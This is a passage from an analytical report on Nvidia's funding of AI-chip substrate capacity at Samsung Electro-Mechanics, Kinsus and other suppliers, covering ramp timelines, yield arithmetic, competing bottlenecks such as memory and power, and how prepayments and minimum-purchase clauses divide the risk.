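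Those shares are plausible but far from certain. The September announcement said the investment rested on partnerships with large technology customers that included financial support and guaranteed long-term demand. It also listed automotive electronics among the markets for the substrates, which is consistent with Tesla's involvement. But EconoTimes' *Samsung and NVIDIA Expand South Korean Substrate Output for AI Chips* (2026) notes that the companies have not confirmed the 3.7 trillion won or Tesla's role. Their announcements name both Sejong and Busan, so the reported money might also cover work at Busan. If the payments are advances that Samsung Electro-Mechanics must credit against later purchases, its eventual share of the cost would exceed the remaining 13%.

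| Item | Amount | What the companies have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Sejong expansion | 4.27 trillion won ($3.14 billion) | Samsung Electro-Mechanics reported the amount in a filing |
| Vietnam expansion | 2.51 trillion won ($1.9 billion) | Samsung Electro-Mechanics announced the amount |
| Nvidia's contribution agreed in October | Reportedly 2.6 trillion won ($2 billion) | Samsung Electro-Mechanics says Nvidia agreed to provide funding, but gives no sum |
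| Tesla's contribution | Reportedly 1.1 trillion won ($0.8 billion) | Nothing |
| Further Nvidia funding discussed in November | Not disclosed | Samsung Electro-Mechanics says Nvidia is reviewing it |
| Dedicated lines at Busan | Not disclosed | Both companies confirm the site, but not the cost |

In July, Samsung Electro-Mechanics promised to invest 15 trillion won in the Busan area by 2040 and 8 trillion in the central region that includes Sejong. The Sejong expansion is part of that plan. The Busan sum is a poor guide to the cost of Nvidia's lines there because it covers well over a decade.

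Nvidia is due to take a significant portion of Samsung Electro-Mechanics' capacity by 2028, but the new Sejong lines will operate for only the last four months of that year, probably with low yields at first. Most of what Nvidia receives in 2028 must therefore come from existing lines or from other additions that start sooner.

The September announcement gave no capacity figure for Sejong, but its $3.14 billion cost allows a rough estimate. KGI's forecasts imply that adding 1% of the world's 2025 ABF capacity costs roughly $220 million, so Sejong would add about 14%. If Nvidia and Tesla received all the new capacity in proportion to their reported payments, Nvidia's share would be about 10% of the world's 2025 total.

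## How much AI hardware the new capacity can support

Most of the substrate capacity that Nvidia reserved in October and November will not reach normal output until 2028 or 2029. In 2027 Nvidia can expect some extra supply from Samsung Electro-Mechanics' existing lines and Unimicron's KF expansion, and perhaps a little from Kinsus. Even when complete, the October programme will increase substrate supply more slowly than Nvidia expects its revenue to grow next year. More powerful packages, higher prices and other suppliers can make up much of the difference.

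### When the new lines start

The table combines the dates that Nvidia and its suppliers have announced. Nvidia plans to launch Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its next generation, Feynman, in 2028 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

| Period | Substrates for Nvidia | Packaging, testing and new products |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Samsung Electro-Mechanics starts deliveries from existing lines | Vera Rubin ships in volume |
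| First half of 2027 | Unimicron's KF lines start (Q2) | KYEC starts volume testing in Singapore (February) and the United States (April) |
| Second half of 2027 | Kinsus starts production at Youth | SPIL reaches 15 times its current optical-engine capacity (mid-2027); Rubin Ultra due during 2027 |
| First half of 2028 | Ibiden's added Ono lines start to ramp (Q1); KF reaches full output (mid-2028) | Feynman due during 2028 |
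| Second half of 2028 | Kinsus reaches its capacity target (Q3); Sejong starts mass production (September) | Amkor completes its Korean expansion; SPIL doubles optical engines again (end of 2028) |
| 2029 | Samsung Electro-Mechanics starts full-scale production; Nvidia's 2.5-times target falls due (about October) | SPIL adds dedicated packaging capacity (mid-2029) |

These dates refer to different stages. Ibiden allowed about nine months at Ono between finishing the first building and starting mass production. Qualification and then raising yields take more time.

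A hypothetical line shows how much the last stage matters. Suppose that after qualification it runs at 25% of its planned volume in the first quarter, 50% in the second, 75% in the third and 100% in the fourth. Its yield is 40% in the first quarter, rises to 50%, 60% and 70% in the next three, and eventually settles at 80%. In its first nine months, the line makes only as many good substrates as it will later make in three months. Over the first year, it makes 47% of its eventual annual output of good substrates.

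If KF started on 1 April 2027 and followed this path, it would produce one normal quarter's output that year. A 1 July start would yield about six weeks' worth of normal output, and a December start would yield almost nothing.

Finished substrates then have to go through packaging, testing and rack assembly, each of which can add weeks. Data-centre operators also need time to install the systems, so the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes a lag between Nvidia recording a sale and a customer being able to use the chips. According to Kerravala, the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell.

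The autumn agreements can therefore contribute little to the growth Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Most of that year's substrates must come from capacity that suppliers were already adding, such as the earlier stages of the Ono plant, from better yields, or from lines that now serve other customers.

### Why revenue and computing power can grow faster than substrates

Growth to 2.5 times over three years averages about 36% a year. The table compares this rate with others. The two KGI rows cover the whole ABF market from 2025 to 2028.

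| Measure | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| World ABF capacity, KGI forecast | 23% |
| Nvidia's substrate capacity, October 2026 to October 2029 | 36% |
| World ABF demand by area, KGI forecast | 39% |
| Nvidia's revenue, fiscal 2028 forecast | About 75% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | About 150% |

In August, Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for fiscal 2028. It raised the forecast to 75% in November, and Kress reaffirmed the new figure on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Expected fiscal 2027 revenue, the base for that growth, has also risen. Nvidia's fourth-quarter forecast of $130 billion would bring it to about $424 billion, and 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $742 billion, compared with the $699 billion implied by the August figures.

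The substrate target may not include Kinsus. In an October report, Wang says the target covers capacity at Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Unimicron, and lists Kinsus among the companies Nvidia was reportedly still negotiating with. But including Kinsus would not change the growth rate much. If Kinsus supplies 30% of Nvidia's substrates today and grows to 3.5 times its current level while the rest grows to 2.5 times, the total grows to 2.8 times its current level, or by 41% a year.

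Higher prices can account for part of the difference between substrate growth and revenue growth. If Nvidia sold 36% more hardware in fiscal 2028, revenue per unit would have to rise 29% for total revenue to grow 75%. Some of that increase would cover the cost of memory. In August, Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 75% to 71–72% by the fourth quarter because of memory prices. It expected a partial recovery in fiscal 2028 as its price increases took effect, according to 권 and 황 (2026), in *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"…메모리 병목에도 AI 수요 자신[컨콜종합]*.

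Computing power can grow faster than the number of packages because each new generation of chips provides more computing power per package. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Computing power per chip therefore rose by about 21%. If the number of Nvidia's packages increased by 36% a year, the average package would have to become 84% more powerful each year for the company's total computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year.

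Larger packages mean that performance per package has to rise faster. If panel capacity grows to 2.5 times its current level while the typical package grows from 75 to 100 mm, the number of packages rises by only 20% a year. At a constant yield, performance per package would then have to rise by 108% a year. Some of that gain would come from the larger size, since a larger package usually contains more silicon and memory.

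The 2.5-fold growth in computing power is an estimate for all AI chips, not only Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that growth was about sixfold in 2023 and sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but that slowdown is not statistically significant. It may only reflect the gap between two product generations, because the data end before Nvidia recorded any Rubin sales.

Growth estimates also depend on what is measured. Over one year, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing power at 8-bit precision, a common number format for AI, grew 2.6-fold. Neither figure directly measures growth in substrates.

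Idle capacity could also help, but there seems to be little. Samsung Electro-Mechanics used 89% of its package substrate capacity in the first half of 2026, so running every line at full volume would raise output by only 12%. Stocks of finished systems can help for a few months. One reseller told Martin that some manufacturers quoted delivery times of 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two because it had built them in advance.

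Besides Kinsus, Nvidia was reportedly discussing additional capacity with AT&S, Nan Ya PCB and LIST, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese circuit-board group Zhen Ding. Wang adds that Unimicron bought a plant in Hukou from the tyre maker Bridgestone in September for more than NT$10 billion, reportedly with strong support from Nvidia. Using an existing building could save a year or two of construction, but the plant would still need machines and qualification.

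### From square metres to accelerators

None of the announcements gives the substrate area the new lines will produce, so the number of accelerators they could support is unknown. A hypothetical increase of 10,000 square metres a year can show how widely that number could vary. This increase is about 1.4% of Samsung Electro-Mechanics' reported annual capacity for all package substrates.

The example uses the common 510 by 515 mm panel, so 10,000 square metres is about 38,000 panels. It assumes that all the area goes to Rubin-type racks, each with 72 accelerators among its 144 large packages, and that all the packages are the same size. It ignores panel margins and later losses, and assumes every other part is available.

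| Package size | Yield | Good substrates a year | Accelerators | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 × 75 mm | 80% | 1,097,000 | 548,000 | 7,600 |
| 75 × 75 mm | 50% | 685,000 | 343,000 | 4,800 |
| 100 × 100 mm | 80% | 761,000 | 381,000 | 5,300 |
| 100 × 100 mm | 50% | 476,000 | 238,000 | 3,300 |

The same area supports 2.3 times as many accelerators in the best case as in the worst. Yield accounts for slightly more of this difference than package size does. Raising yield from 50% to 80% gives 60% more good substrates, while using the smaller package gives 44% more.

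Layer count could widen the range further. If a supplier had measured the 10,000 square metres on ten-layer panels and Nvidia needed twenty layers, the same machines would finish 44% as many panels, and the worst case would fall to about 106,000 accelerators.

Kress said in August that Amazon would deploy another two million Nvidia GPUs, according to 권 and 황. If each GPU were one accelerator in a rack like the one above, the GPUs would need 36,000 to 84,000 square metres of panels. That range is too wide to show whether a particular expansion could supply Amazon, even if the expansion's floor area were public.

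### Whether substrates are the scarcest part

Memory was probably the part that most limited Nvidia's shipments in August 2026. 권 and 황 report that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, and that most of the increase was for memory over several years. The new memory commitments therefore exceeded $80 billion, far more than all the known and reported payments for substrates.

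Spending alone does not show which part is scarcer, because each accelerator's memory costs much more than its substrate. But Kress also singled out memory when explaining Nvidia's supply problems, and the company had just raised its estimate of the increase in memory prices.

HBM supply will probably remain difficult to expand. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with SK Hynix, citing long development cycles, advanced factories and heavy investment. In July, NVIDIA (2026) announced letters of intent with SK Hynix's parent group for a programme of more than $500 billion, covering memory and AI data centres. Letters of intent usually leave the binding terms for later, so that sum is a poor guide to future memory output.

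If a later package used sixteen stacks of HBM instead of Rubin's eight, memory makers would have to double their output of stacks to support the same number of accelerators. The larger package would also need more substrate area.

Evidence that substrates limit AI hardware is clearer for buyers other than Nvidia. In July, Samsung Electronics was reportedly struggling to obtain large FC-BGA substrates for custom AI chips (Wang, 2026, *Samsung struggles to secure AI chip substrates, report says*). Suppliers wanted purchase guarantees, advance payments or direct orders from the final customer before they would allocate capacity. Samsung Electronics belongs to the same group as Samsung Electro-Mechanics, so even a close relationship with a substrate maker does not seem to guarantee supply.

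Nvidia can pay more than most of its competitors, so it may get enough substrates for its own products while the market as a whole is short and other companies have to delay theirs. In that case, substrates would limit the world's output of AI chips more than they limit Nvidia's.

Substrates could also become Nvidia's tightest limit later. KGI expects the market-wide shortage to worsen in 2028, when Nvidia's largest substrate expansions will still be ramping up.

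Advanced packaging is the other close candidate. Amkor's plan to more than quadruple interposer wafer capacity in South Korea by the end of 2028 implies growth of almost 90% a year, well above the 36% for substrates. But TSMC does much of this work for Nvidia, and if its much larger capacity grew by only 30% a year, Amkor's growth would make less difference than the rate suggests. New designs may also slow output. Amkor (2026) is working with Nvidia on denser connections and new ways to combine chips, and its engineers will have to learn to make these at good yields.

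### Film, glass cloth, machines and electricity

The four main ABF expansions for Nvidia all depend on the same few materials. Demand for Ajinomoto's film grows with the number of layers in a panel as well as its area. A panel with twenty layers, two of them in its core, needs eighteen sheets of film, so 10,000 square metres of these panels would use 180,000 square metres of film, before trimming waste. The same area of ten-layer panels would use 80,000 square metres.

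Each failed substrate also wastes the film used to make it. At a 50% yield, making one good substrate uses twice as much film as the substrate contains, compared with 1.25 times at 80%. New lines with low yields will use far more film than ends up in good substrates, and several of these lines will start within about eighteen months of each other.

The glass cloth in the core is a separate risk. Large packages need cloth that expands very little when heated, which helps the board stay flat. The Japanese company Nittobo is the leading supplier. Other companies make this cloth too, but switching suppliers can change how the board bends and may require new tests. Glass fibre was already in short supply in the first half of 2026.

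Production equipment, which was overtaking materials as the main bottleneck by September, could be a more serious problem for Nvidia's schedule. Unimicron, Kinsus, Ibiden and Samsung Electro-Mechanics all plan to bring lines into production between the second quarter of 2027 and September 2028. If one machine maker falls behind, several of Nvidia's suppliers could be late at the same time. Buying from four substrate makers protects Nvidia if one of them has a fire or poor yields, but not if there is a shortage of machines they all need.

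Electricity limits how many finished systems customers can use. If processors, networking and cooling add 50% to Rubin's 2,300 watts, a gigawatt supports about 290,000 accelerators at full load. The 10,000 square metres in the earlier example would be enough for between 0.8 and 1.9 gigawatts of data centres, depending on package size and yield.

SK Telecom plans a Vera Rubin data centre of up to 2 gigawatts. By the same calculation, it would hold about 580,000 accelerators and need between 11,000 and 24,000 square metres of substrate panels. Power, land and money will probably be harder to secure than the substrate, which one large supplier could make.

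AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, roughly as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New chips add to this load unless operators retire older ones or run them less. But even when some operators have accelerators they cannot connect to the grid, others may have a connection and be waiting for accelerators, so Nvidia can keep selling as long as enough customers have power.

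### What the agreements imply for growth in computing power

Nvidia is committing money years ahead, which is good evidence that it expects demand to continue. It sees customers' plans before the public does. According to Kerravala, Kress also told investors in November that the company's supply agreements extend to the end of the decade.

Expanding substrate supply removes only one obstacle to building more AI hardware, and extra substrates cannot make up for a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. If memory stayed short, Nvidia could still use the new capacity to make larger packages or replace a weaker supplier.

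Nvidia may also grow partly by taking capacity that other companies would have used. Suppose world ABF capacity is 100 units today, and Nvidia's use rises from 20 units to 50 in three years. If total capacity grows to 186, in line with KGI's forecast for 2025 to 2028, other buyers' supply rises from 80 to 136, a gain of 70% compared with Nvidia's 150%. If suppliers build less than KGI expects and the total reaches only 140, other buyers get 90, a gain of just 13%. Nvidia would meet its target in both cases, but the second would leave much less capacity for custom AI chips and ordinary server processors.

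The world's total computing power would keep growing for some time even if annual chip production stopped rising. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the computing power available at the end of that year was new. If the industry had added the same amount in both 2026 and 2027, the stock would have grown by 67% and then 40%, ignoring retirements. The stock can therefore grow without the new substrate factories, but not at close to its recent pace.

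How fast total computing power can grow under Nvidia's substrate target depends heavily on chip design. If the number of packages rose by 36% a year and performance per package doubled every two years, computing power would rise by 92% a year, well below the 150% a year seen since 2024. If performance per package doubled every year, computing power would rise by about 170% a year, slightly faster than the recent rate.

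### Glass cores and larger interposer panels

Substrate makers are developing cores made from a sheet of glass instead of resin and woven glass cloth. Glass is stiff and flat, and its makers can adjust its composition so that it expands at nearly the same rate as silicon, so large packages would bend less. In the earlier example, if less bending raised the yield of a 100 mm package from 50% to 80%, the factory would make 60% more good substrates without another build-up line.

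Glass cores would reduce demand for low-expansion cloth but not necessarily for ABF film, because manufacturers can still use film to build the wiring layers on each side of the glass. The main difficulties are preventing cracks, which can start at a cut edge or a drilled hole, and filling thousands of holes with copper without breaking the sheet.

Glass cores look unlikely to have a large effect on Nvidia's supply before 2029. Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics described their new lines for Nvidia as ABF capacity, and neither said in the announcements that these lines would use glass cores. A supplier that switched to glass now would need new drilling and handling equipment and would have to qualify its substrates again, just when Nvidia wanted its output. Glass is more likely to appear first in a few very large packages, where ordinary cores bend too much, than to replace most of the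 capacity now under construction.

Panel-level packaging makes interposers on square panels. Factories now make most interposers on round silicon wafers 300 mm across, which waste space at the edge when the interposers are large. Only four interposers measuring 100 by 100 mm fit on such a wafer, while nine fit on a 310 mm square panel with 36% more area.

If panel-level packaging reached good yields, it would ease the shortage of advanced packaging and raise demand for substrates, because each additional interposer still needs a substrate underneath. It would also make very large packages cheaper to assemble, and those packages use up substrate panels quickly. The new ABF lines could therefore become more valuable, provided the larger substrates stay flat enough to use.

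Another proposal, CoWoP (chip-on-wafer-on-PCB), would threaten the new factories by removing the package substrate and attaching the interposer directly to the main board. But the main board would then need wiring almost as fine as a substrate's over a much larger area, and a fault anywhere could ruin an expensive assembly. If customers adopted CoWoP, Unimicron and AT&S could keep some of the work because they also make circuit boards. Kinsus depends far more on substrates and would have less other business to rely on.

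## Who pays for the capacity and who carries the risk

A substrate maker's lines could sit idle if a design such as CoWoP replaced its product, or if customers bought fewer AI systems than planned. Nvidia is paying for part of the new capacity in advance, which reduces how much its suppliers have to borrow. But their protection against a fall in demand depends more on how much Nvidia must buy, and neither Kinsus nor Samsung Electro-Mechanics has published that figure.

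### How customer-funded capacity works

The supplier usually repays a capacity prepayment by discounting each delivery. For example, if a customer prepays $400 million and then buys $3 billion of substrates, the supplier could take about $13 off every $100 it invoices.

The advance works much like an interest-free loan that the supplier repays in substrates. At 6% interest, not borrowing $400 million saves the supplier $24 million in the first year. The supplier still eventually pays the full cost of the plant, unless the customer gives up some of its credit.

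Minimum purchase volumes shift more of the risk from the supplier to the customer. Under a take-or-pay clause, the customer must buy an agreed quantity or pay a fee for any shortfall. Without such a clause, a reservation may let the customer use a production line without obliging it to.

Sometimes the customer buys the machines and installs them in the supplier's factory. It then bears the loss if they stand idle, and the supplier usually needs the customer's permission to use them for anyone else. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the customer can try to take back machines it owns, but a customer with only a claim to a refund may have to wait alongside other creditors.

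The contract also has to cover delays and cancellations. If the production line is late, the customer may have the right to get a refund, collect a payment for each week of delay, or buy elsewhere. If the customer cancels, the supplier may keep the unused prepayment or charge for materials it has already bought.

Few of these terms are public for Nvidia's two November agreements.

| Term | Kinsus | Samsung Electro-Mechanics |
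|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's money | Reportedly NT$33 billion, according to the chair of Kinsus's parent company | Confirmed by the supplier without a sum; reportedly 2.6 trillion won |
| Form of payment | Not disclosed | Capacity prepayment, according to Wang |
| Minimum purchases | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, but the supplier says customers have guaranteed long-term demand for Sejong |
| Length | Multi-year | Multi-year |

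Neither company's published terms cover credits against purchases, ownership of the machines, late delivery or cancellation. The form of payment is a little clearer for Samsung Electro-Mechanics. In October, Wang reported Huang's announcement at a Berlin conference that Nvidia would provide capacity prepayments to Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Ibiden and Unimicron. With a prepayment, the supplier would normally own the equipment, but Samsung Electro-Mechanics calls its deal a joint investment, which could mean that Nvidia will own some of it.

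### A $1 billion plant at full and half demand

An invented example shows how these terms divide a loss. A supplier builds a $1 billion plant, and one customer prepays $400 million. At full use, the supplier sells $600 million of substrates a year from the plant. Materials, power and other costs that rise with output take half of that revenue. Staff and maintenance cost another $60 million a year, regardless of output. The contract lasts five years. The example ignores interest, tax and any value left in the plant at the end.

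At full demand, the supplier sells $3 billion of substrates over the five years. It spends $1.5 billion on variable costs, $300 million on staff and maintenance, and $1 billion on the plant, so it earns $200 million. The customer gets full credit for its prepayment. A minimum purchase clause makes no difference, because the customer buys more than the minimum.

At half demand, sales fall to $1.5 billion and variable costs to $750 million, but the other costs stay the same, so the plant loses $550 million. The customer has used half of its credit, so $200 million of the prepayment remains. The table shows who bears the loss under three contracts. In the last one, the customer must buy at least 80% of the full volume or pay half price for the shortfall.

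| Demand and contract | Supplier | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Full demand, with or without a minimum | Gains $200 million | Loses nothing |
| Half demand, no minimum, supplier refunds the unused prepayment | Loses $550 million | Loses nothing |
| Half demand, no minimum, supplier keeps the unused prepayment | Loses $350 million | Loses $200 million |
| Half demand, 80% minimum | Loses $100 million | Loses $450 million |

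The combined loss at half demand is $550 million under every contract, because none of them can replace the missing sales. With a refund, the supplier loses as much as if it had paid for the whole plant itself, and it has to return $200 million while its sales are weak. With the 80% minimum, the customer can put its remaining credit towards the $450 million fee and pay the other $250 million in cash. A 100% minimum would cost the customer $750 million and leave the supplier with the same profit as at full demand.

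Late delivery mainly hurts the customer. If the plant opens a year late, the interest on $400 million is only about $24 million, but the customer also can't ship any accelerator that needs those substrates.

Losses of this size matter far more to a supplier than to Nvidia. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, so $450 million is about half a day of operating income. A loss of $550 million would be more than five times what Kinsus earned before tax in 2025, so it makes sense for Nvidia to take on much of the risk.

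### Nvidia's supply commitments and prepayments

On 17 November, Nvidia reported that its supply commitments, or obligations to buy components and manufacturing capacity in future periods, had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's automated summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, Constellation Research's *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge*, and the finance chief's commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

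| Quarter ended | Supply commitments ($ billion) | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | |
| January 2026 | 95.2 | +89% |
| April 2026 | 119 | +25% |
| July 2026 | 279 | +134% |
| October 2026 | 390 | +40% |

The commitments grew almost eightfold in a year, while Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled and its quarterly production costs nearly doubled. In the October 2025 quarter, revenue of $57.0 billion and a gross margin of 73.4% implied production costs of about $15 billion, so the commitments equalled about 10 months of costs at that rate. A year later, quarterly costs were about $29 billion and the commitments equalled about 40 months of costs.

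The $390 billion in commitments looks less extreme if Nvidia grows as it expects. Revenue of $742 billion in fiscal 2028, at a gross margin of 72%, would mean production costs of about $208 billion, so the commitments would equal less than two years of costs. According to Jon Peddie Research, Kress said in August that Nvidia had secured critical components for the next several years, so not all of the commitments fall due soon.

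Nvidia has not disclosed the value of either agreement, so no part of this total can safely be assigned to Kinsus or Samsung Electro-Mechanics. The total may not include the Kinsus agreement, because the quarter ended on 25 October and Nvidia announced the agreement more than three weeks later.

Nvidia's accounts list prepayments separately from its obligations, because it has already paid that money. Nvidia had $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements at the end of October 2025, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a digest of its quarterly filing. If "multibillion" means $2 billion or more, the prepayments it announced a year later for KYEC and Ibiden come to at least $3.1 billion, almost as much as that entire balance.

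When Nvidia makes a prepayment, its cash falls and a prepaid asset rises by the same amount, so its profit does not change. If a supplier later delivers, for example, $100 million of substrates and credits $13 million of the prepayment, Nvidia pays $87 million in cash, reduces the prepaid asset by $13 million, and adds $100 million to inventory. It records that cost as an expense only when it sells the finished product. If Nvidia no longer expected to use the rest of a prepayment, it would have to write off that amount, which would reduce its profit.

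A supplier normally records a customer's advance payment as a liability until it delivers, so the money does not immediately increase its profit. But AT&S expects customer payments to lift its earnings this year, so some of that money is probably a fee or a contribution to costs that it doesn't have to credit against later orders.

Inventory consists of materials, unfinished products and finished goods that Nvidia already owns. It almost doubled from $10.1 billion in January 2025 to $19.8 billion that October, according to Game Industry Library, and reached $21.4 billion in January 2026. Inventory rose by 8% in that last quarter while supply commitments rose by 89%, so most of the new risk was in goods that Nvidia had not yet received.

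Nvidia's purchase commitments generally stay off its balance sheet until the goods arrive, unless it expects to lose money on them. As of October 2025, it had set aside $2.77 billion for purchases beyond its expected needs. Earlier that year, the US government began requiring export licences for the H20, an accelerator Nvidia made for China. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter for excess stock and purchases it had already agreed to make.

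Such losses are difficult to estimate because Nvidia has to forecast sales of products that customers may not buy for years. By January, Nvidia's auditor had already identified this estimate as the hardest judgement in its audit, according to Colliander's article *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* (2026) on the Swedish business site Realtid.

### Could there be another glut?

Substrate makers are again expanding based on forecasts made during a shortage. Reservations made during the last shortage did not keep Taiwan's substrate lines busy, and Kinsus's earnings per share fell by more than 99% in 2023.

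The margin for error looks larger this time. Citigroup's 2021 forecasts would have raised demand relative to supply by only 5 to 8% over three years. KGI expects supply to be 29% short of demand in 2028, so demand could be more than a quarter below KGI's forecast before a surplus appeared.

But KGI published that forecast in July, before Samsung Electro-Mechanics announced the Sejong expansion and before Nvidia's autumn agreements. Ibiden's two latest expansions and Samsung Electro-Mechanics' expansion in Vietnam will also add capacity after the forecast ends. A fall in demand in 2029 or 2030 would therefore probably hurt substrate makers more than a fall in 2027, when capacity will still be tight.

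The main reply to this worry is that suppliers are now less exposed because customers contribute money and sign long contracts. If the press reports about Sejong are right, Nvidia and Tesla will pay 87% of the cost, more than twice the share in the $1 billion example.

Intel had similar agreements during the last shortage, including five-year reservations and a joint-venture plant. Larger advances would make suppliers safer this time only if they can keep the unused money or their customers have agreed to substantial minimum purchases.

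Besides supplying Nvidia, substrate makers are taking orders from AMD, Intel and Broadcom, which are willing to share the risk of expansion, and are spreading capacity across these customers to avoid idle lines, Wang reported. This works well if one chip company loses sales to another, because a supplier can switch a line to the second company's products once that company has approved its substrates. But if the whole AI market shrinks, all of these customers may want fewer substrates at the same time.

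Nvidia's ability to keep buying depends heavily on a few types of customer. According to secwatch.observer, the largest cloud companies provided $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter. Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial customers and other businesses provided the remaining $47.5 billion, up 195% from a year earlier.

Some of these faster-growing customers need Nvidia's help to expand. In August, Nvidia said many AI clouds and model makers were growing faster than their "balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support", according to Constellation Research. It had agreed to help selected customers secure land, power and data-centre space. Among other credit support, it had promised up to $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Nvidia had also agreed to spend $29 billion on cloud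 services, probably some of it with companies that buy its chips.

Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November. That is $150 billion more than its supply commitments alone. If AI spending fell sharply, Nvidia could lose sales while still owing its suppliers, and it might also have to cover payments for struggling customers.

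Nvidia could probably afford its substrate contracts in all but the most severe slump. The known and reported payments to Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Kinsus total about $5 billion, assuming Ibiden's is at the low end of its range. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, and it could cut those returns long before it had to break a substrate contract.

A more likely problem is that a contract may not require Nvidia to buy very much. A supplier might also agree to postpone orders because it wants Nvidia's business later. The H20 charge is some evidence that Nvidia bears losses on purchases it no longer needs, but the charge involved only one product, and the rest of Nvidia's business was growing quickly at the time.

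### What is left for AMD and other chipmakers

If Nvidia pays for a line the supplier would not otherwise have built, other customers can keep the capacity they already had. The Kinsus expansion may be an example, because Kinsus could hardly have paid for it alone. If the supplier would have built the line anyway, Nvidia's reservation takes capacity that others could have bought. This may be true of part of Unimicron's KF expansion.

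Even a new line can leave competitors worse off for a while, because it uses machines, film and glass cloth that other lines also need. Martin argues that Nvidia's financial strength is contributing to shortages across the industry. But if Nvidia later needs less than it has reserved, competitors may be able to use lines it helped pay for, provided the contracts allow this.

AMD is also paying to secure supply. It has agreed key terms for AT&S's Malaysian expansion, and Wang reported that by late October it had also invested in substrates, packaging and testing. Investment by AMD and Nvidia had given Taiwanese suppliers a clearer view of demand into 2029 and 2030.

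Suppliers have reasons to keep serving Nvidia's rivals. A substrate maker with only one large customer would have little power to negotiate prices and nowhere else to sell if that customer's products failed. Samsung Electro-Mechanics supplies both AMD and Nvidia, and Ibiden's October investment appears to be for Intel. This suggests that large competitors can still get new capacity, though they may have to pay for it earlier than before.

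Makers of custom chips may find this harder, though many could afford the advance. At the rate in the $1 billion example, a customer that wanted 5% of the plant would prepay $20 million. A supplier may still prefer Nvidia's order, because long production runs of a few designs need fewer qualifications and changes to the line. Custom chip designers can ask the cloud companies that will use their chips to help, for instance by ordering the substrates directly, which is one of the guarantees that suppliers reportedly sought from Samsung Electronics.

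Competition authorities usually judge exclusive supply agreements by how much of the market they close to other buyers and for how long. They may also consider whether an agreement creates capacity that would not otherwise exist. Ibiden and Unimicron together have about 52% of the world's ABF capacity, so reserving most of their output would raise much more concern than reserving only new lines that Nvidia had funded. Nvidia's share of the two companies' output is not public.
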